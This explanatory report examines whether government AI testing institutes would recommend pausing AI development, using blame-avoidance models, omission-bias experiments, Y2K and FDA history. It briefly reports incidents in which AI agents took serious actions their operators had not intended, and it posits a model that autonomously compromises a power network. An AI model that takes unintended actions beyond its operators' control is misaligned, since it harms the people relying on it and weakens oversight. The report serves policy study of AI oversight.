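# Blame, career risk and political override in government calls to pause AI

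## How a government call to pause AI would be made, and the case for doubting it

Several governments run technical institutes that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in late 2023, around the time of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England. Companies let these institutes examine some models before public release, so an institute's staff may be the first people outside a company to learn that a new model has a dangerous ability. They might one day conclude that developers should pause. Whether they would say so, and whether elected leaders would act, depends on who holds which powers and what each person stands to lose.

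Suppose an evaluator at a government institute is testing a model that its developer plans to release in three weeks. The evaluator tells the model to take control of a copy of a power company's network. It succeeds in nine runs out of ten with no human help, whereas the developer's previous model never got past the early stages.

The case is invented but plausible. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, the UK's minister for AI (Narayan, 2026) reported that the length of the hacking tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models were well ahead of that trend. The minister also described a run of incidents over the summer in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) took serious actions that their operators had not intended. OpenAI and Anthropic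 reported some of these incidents, and the UK's testing institute reported others.

### From a test result to a halt

Four steps separate the evaluator's finding from any actual stop: a test result, a recommendation, a decision and enforcement.

An evaluator's test result does not by itself oblige anyone to act, and it rarely amounts to a verdict on whether a model is safe. When the UK institute began testing models before release, techUK (2024), a trade association for British technology firms, explained that the institute intended its tests as early warnings of potential harm, not as certifications that a system was "safe" or "unsafe". Someone still has to judge how likely a real attacker is to use the tested ability, how much damage would follow, and whether the developer can fix the problem in time.

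The next step is the recommendation. The evaluator writes up the finding, a team leader and then the director decide whether to send it upwards, and someone chooses the wording. A *recommendation to pause* is advice from technical staff, or from their agency, that developers should pause; others must decide whether to follow it. Staff have many milder options, such as describing the ability and letting the reader draw the inference, or quietly asking the company for a stronger safeguard.

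The UK's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, received real advice of the milder kind in November 2026. The AI Security Institute wrote to him that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, that there was evidence of this speeding up development, and that how far it would go was highly uncertain. This passage was a warning and did not include a request for anyone to stop. Burnham read from the letter in front of MPs the day after it arrived and promised to make it public that afternoon, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published by the MP Liam Byrne (2026).

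The decision belongs to elected leaders, or to officials who answer to them. They can accept the advice, narrow it, delay acting on it or reject it. Most people who write about these institutes think this is the right arrangement. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concluded that choices about which risks society should accept must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament.

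Enforcement makes a government's decision binding on companies, and it is weak in Britain and the United States. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan appealed to AI companies in October 2026 not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. Without a law behind it, a government's decision is a request that companies may well honour but can also argue with or ignore.

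A company can act on a finding before any of this happens. *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025), a talk by a Stanford political philosopher who worked at the US institute from April 2024 to January 2025, gives a reason to expect some cooperation. Companies benefit from government testing because they can say that someone outside the company has tested their models, and they may be better placed if someone sues them after a disaster. A company that ignored a frightening result would lose much of that benefit. This gives the evaluator some leverage over one company's release date, but very little over the industry as a whole.

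Because of that difference, this report distinguishes a pause from a suspension. A *pause* is a temporary stop to training or releasing advanced AI models that applies to all leading developers. A *suspension* is an order or request that stops one model, one company or one line of work, such as the US government's suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 in 2026. The evaluator's finding concerns a single model, so on its face it supports a suspension. To justify a pause, someone must also claim, for example, that the other developers are close to the same ability, or that stopping one of them would only give the lead to the next.

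Officials can make two kinds of mistake. A *false alarm* is recommending or ordering a stop when the danger was not real. For example, if the copied network lacked defences that every real power company has, a halt would have cost the developer money and deprived the public of a useful product for no benefit. A *missed alarm* is failing to recommend or order a stop when the danger was real.

How the two errors come about depends on the *default*, meaning what happens if the regulator does nothing. In most countries, a new medicine stays off the market by default until an agency approves it. In Britain or the United States, a company by default releases a new AI model on the day it has chosen. The evaluator in the example can therefore cause a missed alarm by writing nothing, but causing a false alarm requires a memo with a name on it.

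### What the American, British and European bodies may do

The American unit has had three names in about three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Reich recalled that Congress never authorised or funded it, so the department paid for it out of "couch change". Its job was to inform the policymakers who might make rules, and its staff always stressed that they did not certify models as safe. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. The unit was renamed again in autumn 2026, when the federal government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI (Terrill, 2026, *What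 AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

NIST's official account of the unit's role, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable" ones such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The account does not call it a regulator or list any power to delay or stop a model. The voluntary agreements do cover most of the industry's leading firms. In 2026 the unit added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, with testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships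 With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

A finding like the one in the example might not start at CAISI. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The order also invites developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them. In *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the law firm McDermott pointed out to its clients that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. The order gives officials a better chance of finding a danger in time, but by default developers can still release models without government approval.

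Britain's institute is bigger and better funded, with roughly eight times the $10 million a year that CAISSI gets. It too has changed its name, from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute, and it now sits in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. Its stated mission is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding" of the risks, and it calls itself a research organisation. It is not a regulator, as techUK told its members in 2024 and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said in November 2026. The committee also listed ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of any legal right of access to models and of any power to restrict or halt their deployment.

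This was deliberate. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, traces a long preference for regulating the uses of AI through existing agencies. Ministers created the institute to monitor risks but, unlike the EU, chose not to regulate the development of the most advanced models. The paper proposes a new regulator to do that. The government has since moved part of the way. In October 2026 it proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms anywhere in the world. If Parliament passes the clause, testing in Britain will no longer depend on the companies' goodwill.

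The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. Reich cited its work as an example of governing AI through the coercive force of binding law, rather than through a profession's own norms and standards. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Independent scientists can also start the process with a formal warning, called a qualified alert.

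So the EU has the enforcement step that Britain and the United States lack. But the power covers a model's presence on the European market, not its training in California, and the Commission uses it on one provider at a time, which makes it a power of suspension. The Commission, whose members are politicians, also has the final say.

### The sceptical argument

The evaluator in the example therefore chooses what to write and controls almost nothing after that. From this position a sceptic can argue as follows:

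1. Staff lose more by raising a false alarm than by staying silent.
2. A justified pause looks much like a mistaken one, because in both cases the harm never happens.
3. Leaders can reject the advice, bury it or punish the people who gave it.
4. Industry pressure and foreign rivalry give leaders reasons to do so.

The conclusion is that nobody can rely on a government agency to start a pause, even when the danger is real, though one might. Two arguments support this, and either would be enough. The first is that staff will keep quiet, so it makes no difference how open-minded the president is. The second is that the president will refuse even if staff speak up. The second problem also makes the first worse, because an evaluator who expects the minister to shelve the memo would be taking a personal risk without achieving anything.

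The claim about what staff lose holds only if they expect a false alarm to hurt them more than staying silent about a real danger, after allowing for how likely each is. People tend to consider only the false alarm, after which the developer has lost weeks of sales, outside experts have found the flaw in the test, and everyone knows which evaluator wrote the memo. But if the evaluator says nothing and an attacker then uses the model to black out a city, investigators will want to know who had seen the test results. Whether the claim holds is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between agencies.

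The second premise is too strong if taken literally. Staff can keep testing the model during a halt, and they may well confirm that the ability is real. But they can't observe whether anyone would have used it against an actual power company, which is the part the developer will dispute.

The American unit offers the most evidence that leaders can override or punish officials. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, found that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The unit had no permanent leader; one director had lost the job in April within days of getting it, and the next resigned after a few months. It had also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, though NIST still issues the unit's draft guidance on testing methods. There is no sign that the unit has recommended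 a pause, so none of this shows that anyone has buried such a recommendation, but it does show that little would prevent it. Burnham's handling of the November letter is evidence on the other side, but publishing a warning that asked for no halt did the Prime Minister little harm.

CAISSI's director has a motive not to recommend a pause, because doing so would conflict with much of the rest of the job. The unit's duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. In March, NIST (2026) presented slides that listed the spread of AI through the US economy first among the unit's focus areas and also included tracking competition with China.

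It is hard to find anyone who has defended the whole argument about AI in print. The critics in the Associated Press investigation come closest. They fear that politics could leave the centre's findings "altered or muted" in deference to the technology industry. They worry about what leaders might do and why, but do not address whether staff would speak up in the first place. One small clue is that the investigation's two sources, both former officials, asked for anonymity to protect people still working there from repercussions, though talking to a reporter is much riskier than writing a memo to a minister. ABC News also reported the opposite view of the White House arrangement, that being closer to the president could bring the unit more attention and perhaps more money.

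There are two main replies to this argument. One is that regulators in other fields, especially those who approve medicines, have a reputation for stopping too much rather than too little, which is the opposite of what the argument implies. The other is that institutions can change the incentives, which is why Brookings, in *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*, urged Congress to establish the American unit permanently in law and staff it with well-paid, nonpartisan experts.

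## Why officials may be blamed more for a mistaken pause than for a missed danger

*Blame asymmetry* is the difference between the blame an official expects for a false alarm and the blame they expect for a missed danger. The definition uses expected blame because a harsh but unlikely punishment can deter less than a mild but certain one.

### When an official who fears blame would call for a pause

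Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of a pause to society, and L the loss that a pause would avert if the danger is real. Society bears C either way but avoids L only if the danger is real, so a pause saves pL on average. Society should therefore pause when pL is greater than C, or p is greater than C/L. This ratio is society's *decision threshold*, the probability of danger above which it should pause.

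Now take an official who cares about nothing except avoiding blame. Nobody is quite like this, but the extreme case shows which way blame pushes. Four more quantities matter:

- F, the blame for a pause that looks needless
- M, the blame for a missed danger
- a, the chance that investigators trace the missed danger to this official
- r, the chance that people recognise a justified pause as justified

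Suppose the official calls for a pause and gets it. If the danger wasn't real, the official takes blame F. If it was real, nothing bad happens, and with probability r people understand why and don't blame the official. Otherwise they decide the pause was needless, and the official still takes blame F. The official avoids blame only if the danger was real and people recognise it, which has probability pr, so the expected blame for calling for a pause is F(1 − pr).

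Suppose instead that the official says nothing. If the danger isn't real, nobody blames the official. If it is, disaster follows, and investigators have probability *a* of finding out who withheld the warning. The expected blame for silence is therefore *paM*.

The official calls for a pause when F(1 − pr) is less than paM. Collecting the terms that contain p gives:

p > F / (aM + rF)

C and L no longer appear in the formula, so the severity of the disaster matters to this official only insofar as a worse disaster brings more blame. The formula also assumes that the activity continues by default, which is true of releasing an AI model but not of selling a new medicine.

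An official's interests can differ widely from society's, as an invented example shows. Suppose a pause causes a loss of 1 and, if the danger is real, prevents a loss of 100. Society should then pause whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. Suppose also that F is 10 and M is 20, so people are twice as angry about a missed danger as about a pause that looks needless.

| Chance that investigators trace a missed danger to the official (a) | Chance that people recognise a justified pause (r) | Official's threshold |
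|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 125%, so the official never calls |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 38% |
| 1 | 1 | 33% |

In the first row, the official stays silent even when certain that the danger is real. Calling a pause would bring an expected blame of 8, because people would think it needless four times out of five, while silence would bring an expected blame of 6.

Even in the last row, where investigators never fail and the public recognises every justified pause, the official's threshold is still 33 times society's. Raising r helps only officials who turn out to be right. If society pauses at a danger of just over 1%, about 99 of every 100 such pauses will be false alarms, and the official takes the full blame for each. Lowering F would help much more. If people blamed a false alarm a hundredth as much, so that F was 0.1, the official's threshold in the first row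 would fall from "never" to under 2%.

Officials may also decline to recommend a pause because they think it would do too much harm. If C were 50 instead of 1, society's own threshold would be 50%, and an official who kept quiet at 30% would be doing the right thing. Outsiders can find it hard to distinguish this ordinary caution from fear of blame, since an official who fears blame will naturally talk about the harm of a pause too.

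Blame asymmetry is also easy to confuse with two of its possible causes. *Omission bias* is the tendency to judge a harmful act as worse than an equally harmful failure to act. If the public has this bias, F rises relative to M. But the official's threshold in the table is far too high even though M is double F. The *preparedness paradox*, a general form of the sceptic's second premise, is that successful prevention looks unnecessary, which corresponds to a low r in the model.

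### Experiments on harmful acts and harmful silence

*Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) reports the classic experiment on omission bias. In it, 57 students read a story about John, a club tennis player who is about to face the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper, which is in the club's house dressing. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it unprompted and John says nothing. In both, John wants Ivan to fall ill, and Ivan does. Students often rated John as less immoral when he kept quiet, and those who did so tended to think that his silence hadn't caused the illness.

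Further experiments by the same team suggested that people excuse an omission partly because another cause stands out, and partly because the harm would have happened even if the person had been absent or ignorant. Both reasons apply to an evaluator who withholds a test result before an attacker blacks out a city. The attacker is the obvious culprit, and the blackout would have happened even if the evaluator had been away.

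Critics objected that the students had seen all the endings side by side, which might have produced the difference. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, reran the experiment online with 313 Americans and showed each of them only one ending per story. People still rated the harmful act as more immoral than the silence, by a little under half a standard deviation, so the average person judging the act was harsher than roughly two-thirds of those judging the silence. The gap in how much responsibility they assigned was about the same size.

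*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found almost the same average effect, 0.45 standard deviations. The margin of error was wide (0.14 to 0.77), and there were some signs that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was stronger when people assigned blame than when they made decisions themselves.

Omission bias is probably real and moderate, but it may be weaker for staff at a testing institute. *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions* (Haidt and Baron, 1996) reports three experiments in which the gap between how people judged harmful acts and omissions was smaller when the person in the story had a high-responsibility role. An evaluator whose job is to find dangers surely has such a role.

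People usually expect someone to regret a failed action more than a failed inaction. *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues, 2002) found that this changes after an earlier bad outcome, because doing nothing then looks abnormal. The study measured regret, not blame. Still, after the incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026, an official who did nothing about the next warning might look more abnormal than one who did nothing in 2024.

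A bigger reason not to rest the whole argument on omission bias is that the experiments compare an act and an omission that do equal harm. In the worked example, a missed danger does 100 times as much harm as a needless pause, and a moderate leniency towards omissions can't come close to offsetting that difference.

Outcome bias, which Spranca and colleagues discuss alongside omission bias, may do more to keep F high. Baron and Hershey had earlier found that people rated the same decision as better or worse depending on how it turned out, even when they knew everything the decision-maker had known. If an evaluator correctly puts the chance of a danger at 10% and calls for a pause, the danger will turn out not to be real nine times out of ten, and observers will then tend to see a sensible call as foolish. The same bias would also lead them to blame a colleague who reasonably kept quiet about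 a 0.1% danger that turned out to be real, but that would happen only one time in a thousand.

### The Year 2000 repairs

The best-known argument over whether prevention was needed is about the Year 2000 bug. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 many systems might read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate or stop. Companies and governments spent years finding and repairing the code, and the research firm Gartner estimated the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. Very little went wrong when the date arrived.

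Sceptics pointed out that countries such as Italy and Russia had done much less and also had few problems, and concluded that everyone else had wasted most of the money. Engineers who had worked on the repairs replied that they had found plenty of real faults, and that those countries depended less on computers and ran a lot of foreign software that others had already fixed.

The engineers could also point to faults that slipped through. One led a hospital computer in Sheffield to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. This is good evidence that the bug could hurt people, but much weaker evidence about whether the last $100 billion of repairs was worth paying for.

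Y2K engineers could set a computer's clock forward, run the unrepaired code and watch it fail. This couldn't end the argument, because people mostly disagreed about how much damage the failures would have done. Further tests of an AI model during a pause would have the same limitation.

But a low r does not have to ruin an official's career. John Koskinen, who led the US government's Year 2000 effort, later became city administrator of Washington and then head of the federal tax service. This is only one case, and repairing code is a milder request than a pause because it keeps no products off the market. Even so, people can doubt that a precaution was needed without punishing the official who took it, and the model requires both a large F and a small r.

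### Whether voters punish prevention

Elected leaders answer to voters, not to a line manager. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. This sensitivity doesn't settle which error a leader should fear more, because either error can cause a loss. If a leader orders a pause, people can see the developer's lost sales, while a disaster that never happens doesn't feel like a gain to anyone. If a leader misses a danger and it causes a blackout, the loss is far larger.

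In Weaver's account, politicians who fear blame keep awkward choices off the agenda, find scapegoats, shift responsibility to others, or join whichever side is winning. A minister could shift responsibility to the institute by calling its tests alarmist, and an evaluator could shift it to the minister by describing the danger in full without using the word "pause".

Researchers disagree about how much voters punish unpopular actions. Wenzelburger (2014), in *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk*, pointed to findings that voters do not systematically punish governments for cutting welfare benefits, although such cuts are a clear example of the visible losses Weaver had in mind.

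The main evidence on prevention comes from American floods, storms and fires. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) matched county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. For each county, they added up three years of spending on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning. They then removed national swings and compared each county with itself over time, so that counties that always flood or always vote Republican would not distort the result.

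Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, giving it about 0.8 percentage points more of the vote where relief spending rose from $1 to $10 a person. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar prevented about $15 of future damage. Presidents spent in line with these incentives, and between 1985 and 2004 the federal government averaged about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

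Healy and Malhotra found some support for the explanation that disaster preparation wins no votes because voters reward money paid to them personally. Relief spent on shared benefits, such as clearing debris, won no votes either, even though debris is easy to see. Among several other possible explanations, they listed the preparedness paradox, in which voters can't observe what a disaster would have done without the preparation, but they did not test it. A pause pays voters nothing personally, so a leader who ordered one could still expect little thanks.

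More importantly, Healy and Malhotra found that presidents who spent more on levees neither gained nor lost a detectable number of votes, so their results give no reason to think that F is large.

*Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* examines a closer parallel to a pause, because it concerns an order that restrained companies. California temporarily barred insurers from dropping homeowners in areas exposed to wildfires. The paper found no overall effect on support for incumbents, but modest gains in support where insurers had previously caused little disruption. The comparison is imperfect because the homeowners could see the benefit they were getting.

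The case that voters would punish prevention is mostly theoretical. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a formal model in which voters don't know politicians' motives. Fully rational voters who know that the government spends too little on preventing disasters can then still turn against an incumbent who spends more. A pause could easily make voters suspicious of officials' motives, because halting AI development would help some companies and hurt others.

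Researchers who asked people directly found much more support for prevention. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults and found that 69% would put prevention before relief, while 20% would do the reverse. They also asked people to judge an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. To check the survey answers against real votes, they looked at state referendums on disaster preparedness. Voters had approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects.

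Both sets of results could be true. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters like prevention but rarely hear about it, whereas relief follows a disaster already in the news. Their respondents learned about the governor's spending from the survey itself. If they are right, r depends partly on publicity, which leaders can influence.

The survey is weaker evidence about a disputed pause. It defined prevention for respondents as money that the government spends "to prevent a future disaster", which assumes that the spending averts a real disaster. After a pause, people would argue about whether it had. Respondents' support for prevention that works doesn't show whether they would forgive a leader for a false alarm. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short advised officials that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful,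 both parties support the project and officials explain why it is needed. A pause would probably meet the last condition, but it is doubtful that it would meet the other two.

Officials act on the blame they expect, so their beliefs about voters also matter. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly thought their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. A minister who made the same mistake would avoid a pause just as firmly as one whose voters really opposed it.

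### Very large disasters, and officials who care

The worked example set the blame for a missed danger at 20, which may be much too low. If a model that a government had tested later caused a city-wide blackout, there would be inquiries, resignations and perhaps prosecutions. If M is 1,000 and the rest of the table's first row is unchanged, the official's threshold drops from "never" to about 3%, so an official who expects that much blame has a strong reason to speak up.

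Disasters do sometimes change what the public demands. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government spent heavily on airport security, perhaps too heavily. In January 2005, Californian experts were calling the state's levees a "ticking time bomb." Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, and the following year 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control.

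Public concern about a danger can fade quickly after a disaster. Healy and Malhotra report that in late 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents placed repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, when pollsters asked for the single biggest concern, 2% of voters named flood protection. Public anger also doesn't always reach the people who missed the warning. Most of the news coverage of Katrina was about the bungled rescue effort, not the years of neglect that had left the levees weak.

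Personal blame is also limited. An official can lose a job, a reputation and possibly their liberty, but only once each, while the harm to society can keep growing. If the loss in the example rose from 100 to 10,000, society's threshold would fall from 1% to 0.01%, but the official's threshold would hardly change once M had reached its limit.

In the extreme case, a catastrophe could leave nobody to hold an inquiry. The chance of tracing the mistake to anyone, a, would then be zero, and the formula would reduce to p > 1/r. Since r can't be more than 1, the official's threshold would be at least 100% however small F is, so someone who cared only about blame would never call for a pause to prevent human extinction.

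That is absurd, of course, since the official would die too. Real officials want to live, and they care to some degree about everyone else. Let w stand for how much an official minds one unit of harm to society, compared with one unit of personal blame. The threshold becomes:

p > (F + wC) / (aM + rF + wL)

Because L is so much larger than C, even a little concern for the public greatly lowers an official's threshold. In the first row of the table, a w of 0.1 lowers it from 125% to 56%, and a w of 1 lowers it to about 10%. That is still ten times society's threshold, but such an official would at least speak up about a serious danger. An institute could therefore offset some of its bad incentives by hiring people who worry a great deal about AI. Those people might also give higher estimates of p than their colleagues, and the developer would certainly point this out after a false alarm.

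## Why drug regulators are accused of the opposite error

For fifty years economists have complained that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell, blocks too many of them. If they are right, at least one group of officials readily says no, and the sceptic's claim that staff lose more by raising a false alarm than by staying silent can't be true of officials in general.

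The usual explanation, set out in Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin*, is that the public can see only one of the FDA's two errors. When the agency approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified, and reporters, patient groups and congressional committees want to know who approved it. Patients who die because the agency delayed a good drug are killed by the disease they already had, and hardly anyone connects their deaths with the FDA. The economist Alex Tabarrok wrote in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) that these patients lie in an "invisible graveyard".

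### How strict the FDA is, and how strict it should be

Sam Peltzman made the classic attempt to measure the damage in 1973. He studied a 1962 law that required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and to get FDA approval before selling it. Companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical compounds a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), an admiring magazine profile, reported that he also found the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug without reducing the incidence of ineffective ones, and that the sickness and death the missing drugs would have prevented came to a net cost of $300 million to $400 million a year.

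That total depends on an estimate of how many good drugs would have appeared without the law, a number nobody could observe. The accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 is easier to judge. *Peltzman Revisited* concludes that it had unprecedented net benefits, which suggests that the FDA's normal pace can do great harm in an emergency.

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates how strict the FDA's standard of evidence should be. Companies usually design a drug trial so that a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. A lower limit on that chance keeps out more useless drugs, but makes trials longer or causes more good drugs to fail. The best limit therefore depends on how bad the disease is compared with the side effects of a useless drug.

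A 2015 version of the paper, by Montazerhodjat and Lo, gives results for 25 leading causes of death. They scored each disease from 0 to 1 by combining deaths and disability per patient, given existing treatments. They scored side effects at 0.07 for every drug and assumed a drug entering the trial had an even chance of working. Then they looked for the limit that would do the least total harm to patients, including those in the trial and those waiting for it to end.

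| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug (usual standard: 2.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Leukaemia | 0.21 | 6.4% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

By this measure the usual standard is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other five, which include diabetes and breast cancer and account for about three-quarters of the cases. The exact figures are sensitive to the assumptions. If a drug for pancreatic cancer had a 60% chance of working instead of 50%, the best limit would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%.

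The results are also weak evidence of why regulators chose this standard. Montazerhodjat and Lo trace the customary figures to quality testing in manufacturing, so regulators may use 2.5% more out of habit than out of fear of a scandal. Officials who feared a scandal would presumably be too strict about everything.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA called *Reputation and Power*, thinks its officials mostly protect the agency's reputation. In an interview, Pharmaceutical Executive's *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010), he rejected the ideas that the FDA serves the drug industry or simply obstructs it. In his view, concern for reputation makes the agency strict in some conditions and accommodating in others. An economist who reviewed the book very favourably in Marginal Revolution's *Reputation and Power, a new theory of the FDA* (2010) still found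 him too dismissive of one harm of strictness, the "drug lag", or the delay before Americans got drugs that Europeans could already buy.

The conditions change when the public can see the patients who are waiting. In the 1980s people with AIDS and cancer began to demand experimental drugs in public. A former FDA employee, writing about Carpenter's book in the magazine Asterisk, says the agency then let some patients have unapproved drugs and began to accept fewer trials and earlier signs of benefit. Carpenter thinks these patients influenced the FDA far more than complaints about the drug lag had. In 2016 the head of the FDA's drug review centre overruled her staff to approve Exondys, a treatment for a fatal muscle disease, on limited evidence that it worked. According to Asterisk, the lag has now gone, and the FDA has recently been the fastest reviewer in the world.

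The people who would lose from a halt to AI are more like the AIDS campaigners than the unseen patients of the 1960s. A developer knows its release date and can estimate the sales it would lose each week, and millions of customers have already used the previous model. Officials who stop AI models therefore can't count on the lack of complaints that once protected officials who delayed drugs.

### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

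In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had been at the FDA for a month, received an application to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill that pregnant women in other countries were already taking for morning sickness. According to Drenth's *Guardian of Safety*, her supervisors expected no problems with a sleeping pill. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the law at the time allowed the company to start selling it.

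Kelsey thought the evidence was poor and rejected the application four times, as the company, Merrell, kept resubmitting it. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* describes how a Merrell executive pursued her with calls, letters and visits. In February 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug. She wrote to the executive that the burden of proof lay with the applicant, and that Merrell had apparently known about the nerve damage and not been open about it. He telephoned her boss, called her letter "somewhat libelous" and asked whether she might reconsider it. Her boss backed her. She also asked for proof that the drug would not harm a fetus.

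Late in 1961 researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to missing or malformed limbs in newborns. About 8,000 such babies were born worldwide. Merrell withdrew its application, and in August 1962 President Kennedy gave Kelsey the government's highest civilian award.

The births abroad had shown what would have happened in America if Kelsey had approved the drug. Without them, she would have been known as the reviewer who kept a popular sleeping pill off the market for more than a year because of reports of numbness in the hands and feet. Politicians who could use her story also helped her. Senator Estes Kefauver's staff leaked it to the *Washington Post* in July 1962, when his bill to strengthen drug regulation was struggling in Congress. The bill became law that October.

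An official who stopped an AI model in only one country could be proved right in the same way if the model then did damage elsewhere. A pause that bound every leading developer would allow no such comparison.

Kelsey's job was also easier in one respect than that of an evaluator at an AI institute. She could reject thalidomide because Merrell hadn't shown it was safe, without having to show that it was dangerous. When she first rejected it, she didn't know that it caused birth defects.

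### Keeping a product out and taking it away

*Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (Huber, 1983) distinguishes agencies that screen new products from those that set standards for things already in use. Agencies that screen, such as the FDA, can refuse a product simply because they don't know enough about it, while those that set standards have to produce the evidence themselves. In 1980, for example, the Supreme Court rejected a workplace limit on benzene, a toxic chemical, because the safety agency had not shown a significant risk. Delay also hurts different people in the two cases. A company loses sales while an agency hesitates over its new product, but it can keep selling an existing one.

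The FDA decides both whether to approve new drugs and whether to withdraw approved ones, which allows a rough test of whether its staff are just cautious people. If they were, they should be about as ready to remove a doubtful drug as to keep one out.

Drug regulators don't seem to be accused of the opposite error. Carpenter (2006), in *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation*, observed that companies answer the FDA's requests quickly before approval and lose interest afterwards. By September 2004, companies had promised 1,191 studies of drugs already on sale and had not started 68% of them. The FDA could not fine the companies, and its one real threat, suspending a drug's approval, would also have hurt patients. Congress strengthened the FDA's enforcement powers in 2007.

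The office that had approved a drug also held the legal authority to reconsider it. Carpenter suspected that the office was reluctant to do so because it would have had to admit its own mistake. David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, told the Senate in 2004 that the division that approves a drug "regards it as its own child". Carpenter conceded that this motive was hard to prove.

The FDA's reputation suffered when it failed to act quickly on growing evidence that Vioxx, a best-selling painkiller, caused heart attacks and strokes. The manufacturer, Merck, withdrew the drug in 2004. The share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job on drug safety and effectiveness fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006.

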